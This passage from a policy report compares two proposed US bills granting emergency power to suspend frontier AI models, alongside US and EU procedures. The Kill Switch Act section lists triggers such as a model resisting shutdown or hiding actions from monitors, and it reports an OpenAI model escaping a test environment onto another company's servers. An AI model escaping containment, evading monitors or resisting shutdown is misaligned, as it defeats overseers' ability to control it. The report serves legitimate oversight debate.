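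They also advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. This matters because courts give more protection to a permission someone already holds than to one they have only applied for. If courts treated a release as speech, they might also apply *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a film-censorship system and held that a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and submit to prompt review by a judge.

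### Two bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would create emergency powers over frontier models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains how orders under the act would work. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

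| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident that has already happened |
| Chance to fix the problem first | Yes, unless the risk is too urgent | Not required |
| Length | 45 days provisionally, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding | No limit |
| Challenge | Expedited hearing and federal district court | Petition within 48 hours, and the D.C. Circuit |
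| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

*Congress moves at tech pace* calls the FRONTIER Act "still a visibility bill at heart", since most of it concerns disclosure and audits. But the Act's emergency section is the better designed of the two, because it requires the Secretary to state the conditions for lifting an order, lift it once the developer meets them, and justify the order at the hearing.

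The bill's trigger for suspension is looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, and an imminent one as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A risk can be present for years without any disaster being close, so officials could call almost any covered risk imminent. The time limits would also let a provisional order followed by a final one keep a model offline for 135 days, much of its commercial life.

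The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have ruled out the June order, because Commerce cited a different risk, diversion to foreign military intelligence. To prevent a similar order, legislators would also have to limit export controls on hosted models.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers a model that resists shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, pursues unintended goals, or behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. A reported jailbreak that had hurt nobody would probably not qualify. The bill also excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* explains that the bill responded to an OpenAI model's escape from a testing environment. OpenAI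 could therefore argue that the exclusion covers that incident. The government would reply that a model loose on another company's servers is no longer in a controlled test.

A developer that petitions against an order would have to obey it in the meantime, and the petition would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days, which gives officials little reason to answer. But the bill does more than the FRONTIER Act's emergency section for people who depend on a model. The developer would have to notify users where practicable, and the Secretary would have to consider requiring developers to be able to move operations to a backup or an earlier version. The proposal has raised concerns about business continuity, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

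In early December, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless they pass first. Democrats will then control both houses, but a professor of public affairs told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation. Another obstacle is that the FRONTIER Act would override parts of state laws such as SB 53. Amodei instead wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling federal preemption a "non-starter" during the debate over an earlier draft.

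### Favouritism

A president with broad power to suspend models could use it to help friends. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who blocks one company's new model while approving a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June order the worst version of a licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after release.

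An equal-treatment rule is probably the best protection, because a judge can apply it without working out what an official was thinking. If eight models can write the same exploit, the authority would have to explain why it suspended only one developer's. The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override an order. That would help less because, since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can normally cancel an official's decision only by passing a law, which the president may veto. If orders expire, officials have to justify them again without any vote in Congress.

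Favouritism can also keep a dangerous product on sale, as Boeing's call to the White House suggests. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside verifiers would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. A law could also require the Secretary to give Congress written reasons for refusing to act.

### Who gains from the rules

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also asks who would benefit most from the rules.

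The objection is strongest against requiring approval before release. Testing that costs $30 million would take 5% of the revenue of a company that earns $600 million, but 0.05% for one that earns $60 billion. Large developers also know the most about the tests and would help write them. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, so a legal waiting period would delay Anthropic less than it would delay a competitor that plans no wait.

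Thresholds protect the smallest companies. Anthropic's framework exempts developers with no more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, unless they spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The FRONTIER Act uses licensed verifiers only for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A growing challenger's costs would still jump when it crossed a threshold. A suspension power is a much smaller barrier because companies don't need permission to enter the market. Its only frontier target so far has been one of the largest developers.

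### Speed and foreign competitors

Hearings, experts and appeals can make an emergency power useless, as the X-car case suggests. Aviation and drug law avoid this by letting officials act first and hear the company afterwards. For a hosted model, that review should follow within days. The authority could give the developer its evidence with the order, get an independent retest within a week and hold a hearing within two weeks. Anthropic built its new classifier in about that time, so the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order looks too long.

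No American order binds a developer in China. Amodei, whom Stanton quotes, responds by proposing to combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centres, better security for model weights and a crackdown on distillation. These measures might preserve an American lead over several years, but whether a particular suspension is useful depends on what other models can do. A suspension protects hardly anyone if a foreign model that anyone can download already does the same thing, as Kimi K2.7 did with the flaws in Amazon's report. If no other model can do it, foreign competition is no reason to leave the model online. The law should therefore require officials to explain what harm the order would prevent, given the other models available.

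### The June order and the EU procedure

Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless" and urged Congress to write a framework with standards and a defined process. The EU's process is more developed, but it also lacks a time limit and a plan for users.

| Question | US letter, June 2026 | EU procedure |
|---|---|---|
| What must officials show? | Diversion risk, with no published threshold | "Necessary and appropriate"; urgency and apparent breach for interim measures |
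| Who tests? | Amazon reported the bypass; government results unpublished | AI Office or appointed experts |
| Does the developer see the evidence? | Verbal account only | File access before a fine, but not before interim measures |
| How long does it last? | No end date; 18 days in practice | No stated maximum |
| Are similar models treated alike? | Only two Anthropic models covered | General EU principle of equal treatment |
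| Who reviews it? | Exempt from ordinary court review | EU courts, but pausing a measure is hard |
| How are users protected? | No notice or transition | No transition rule |
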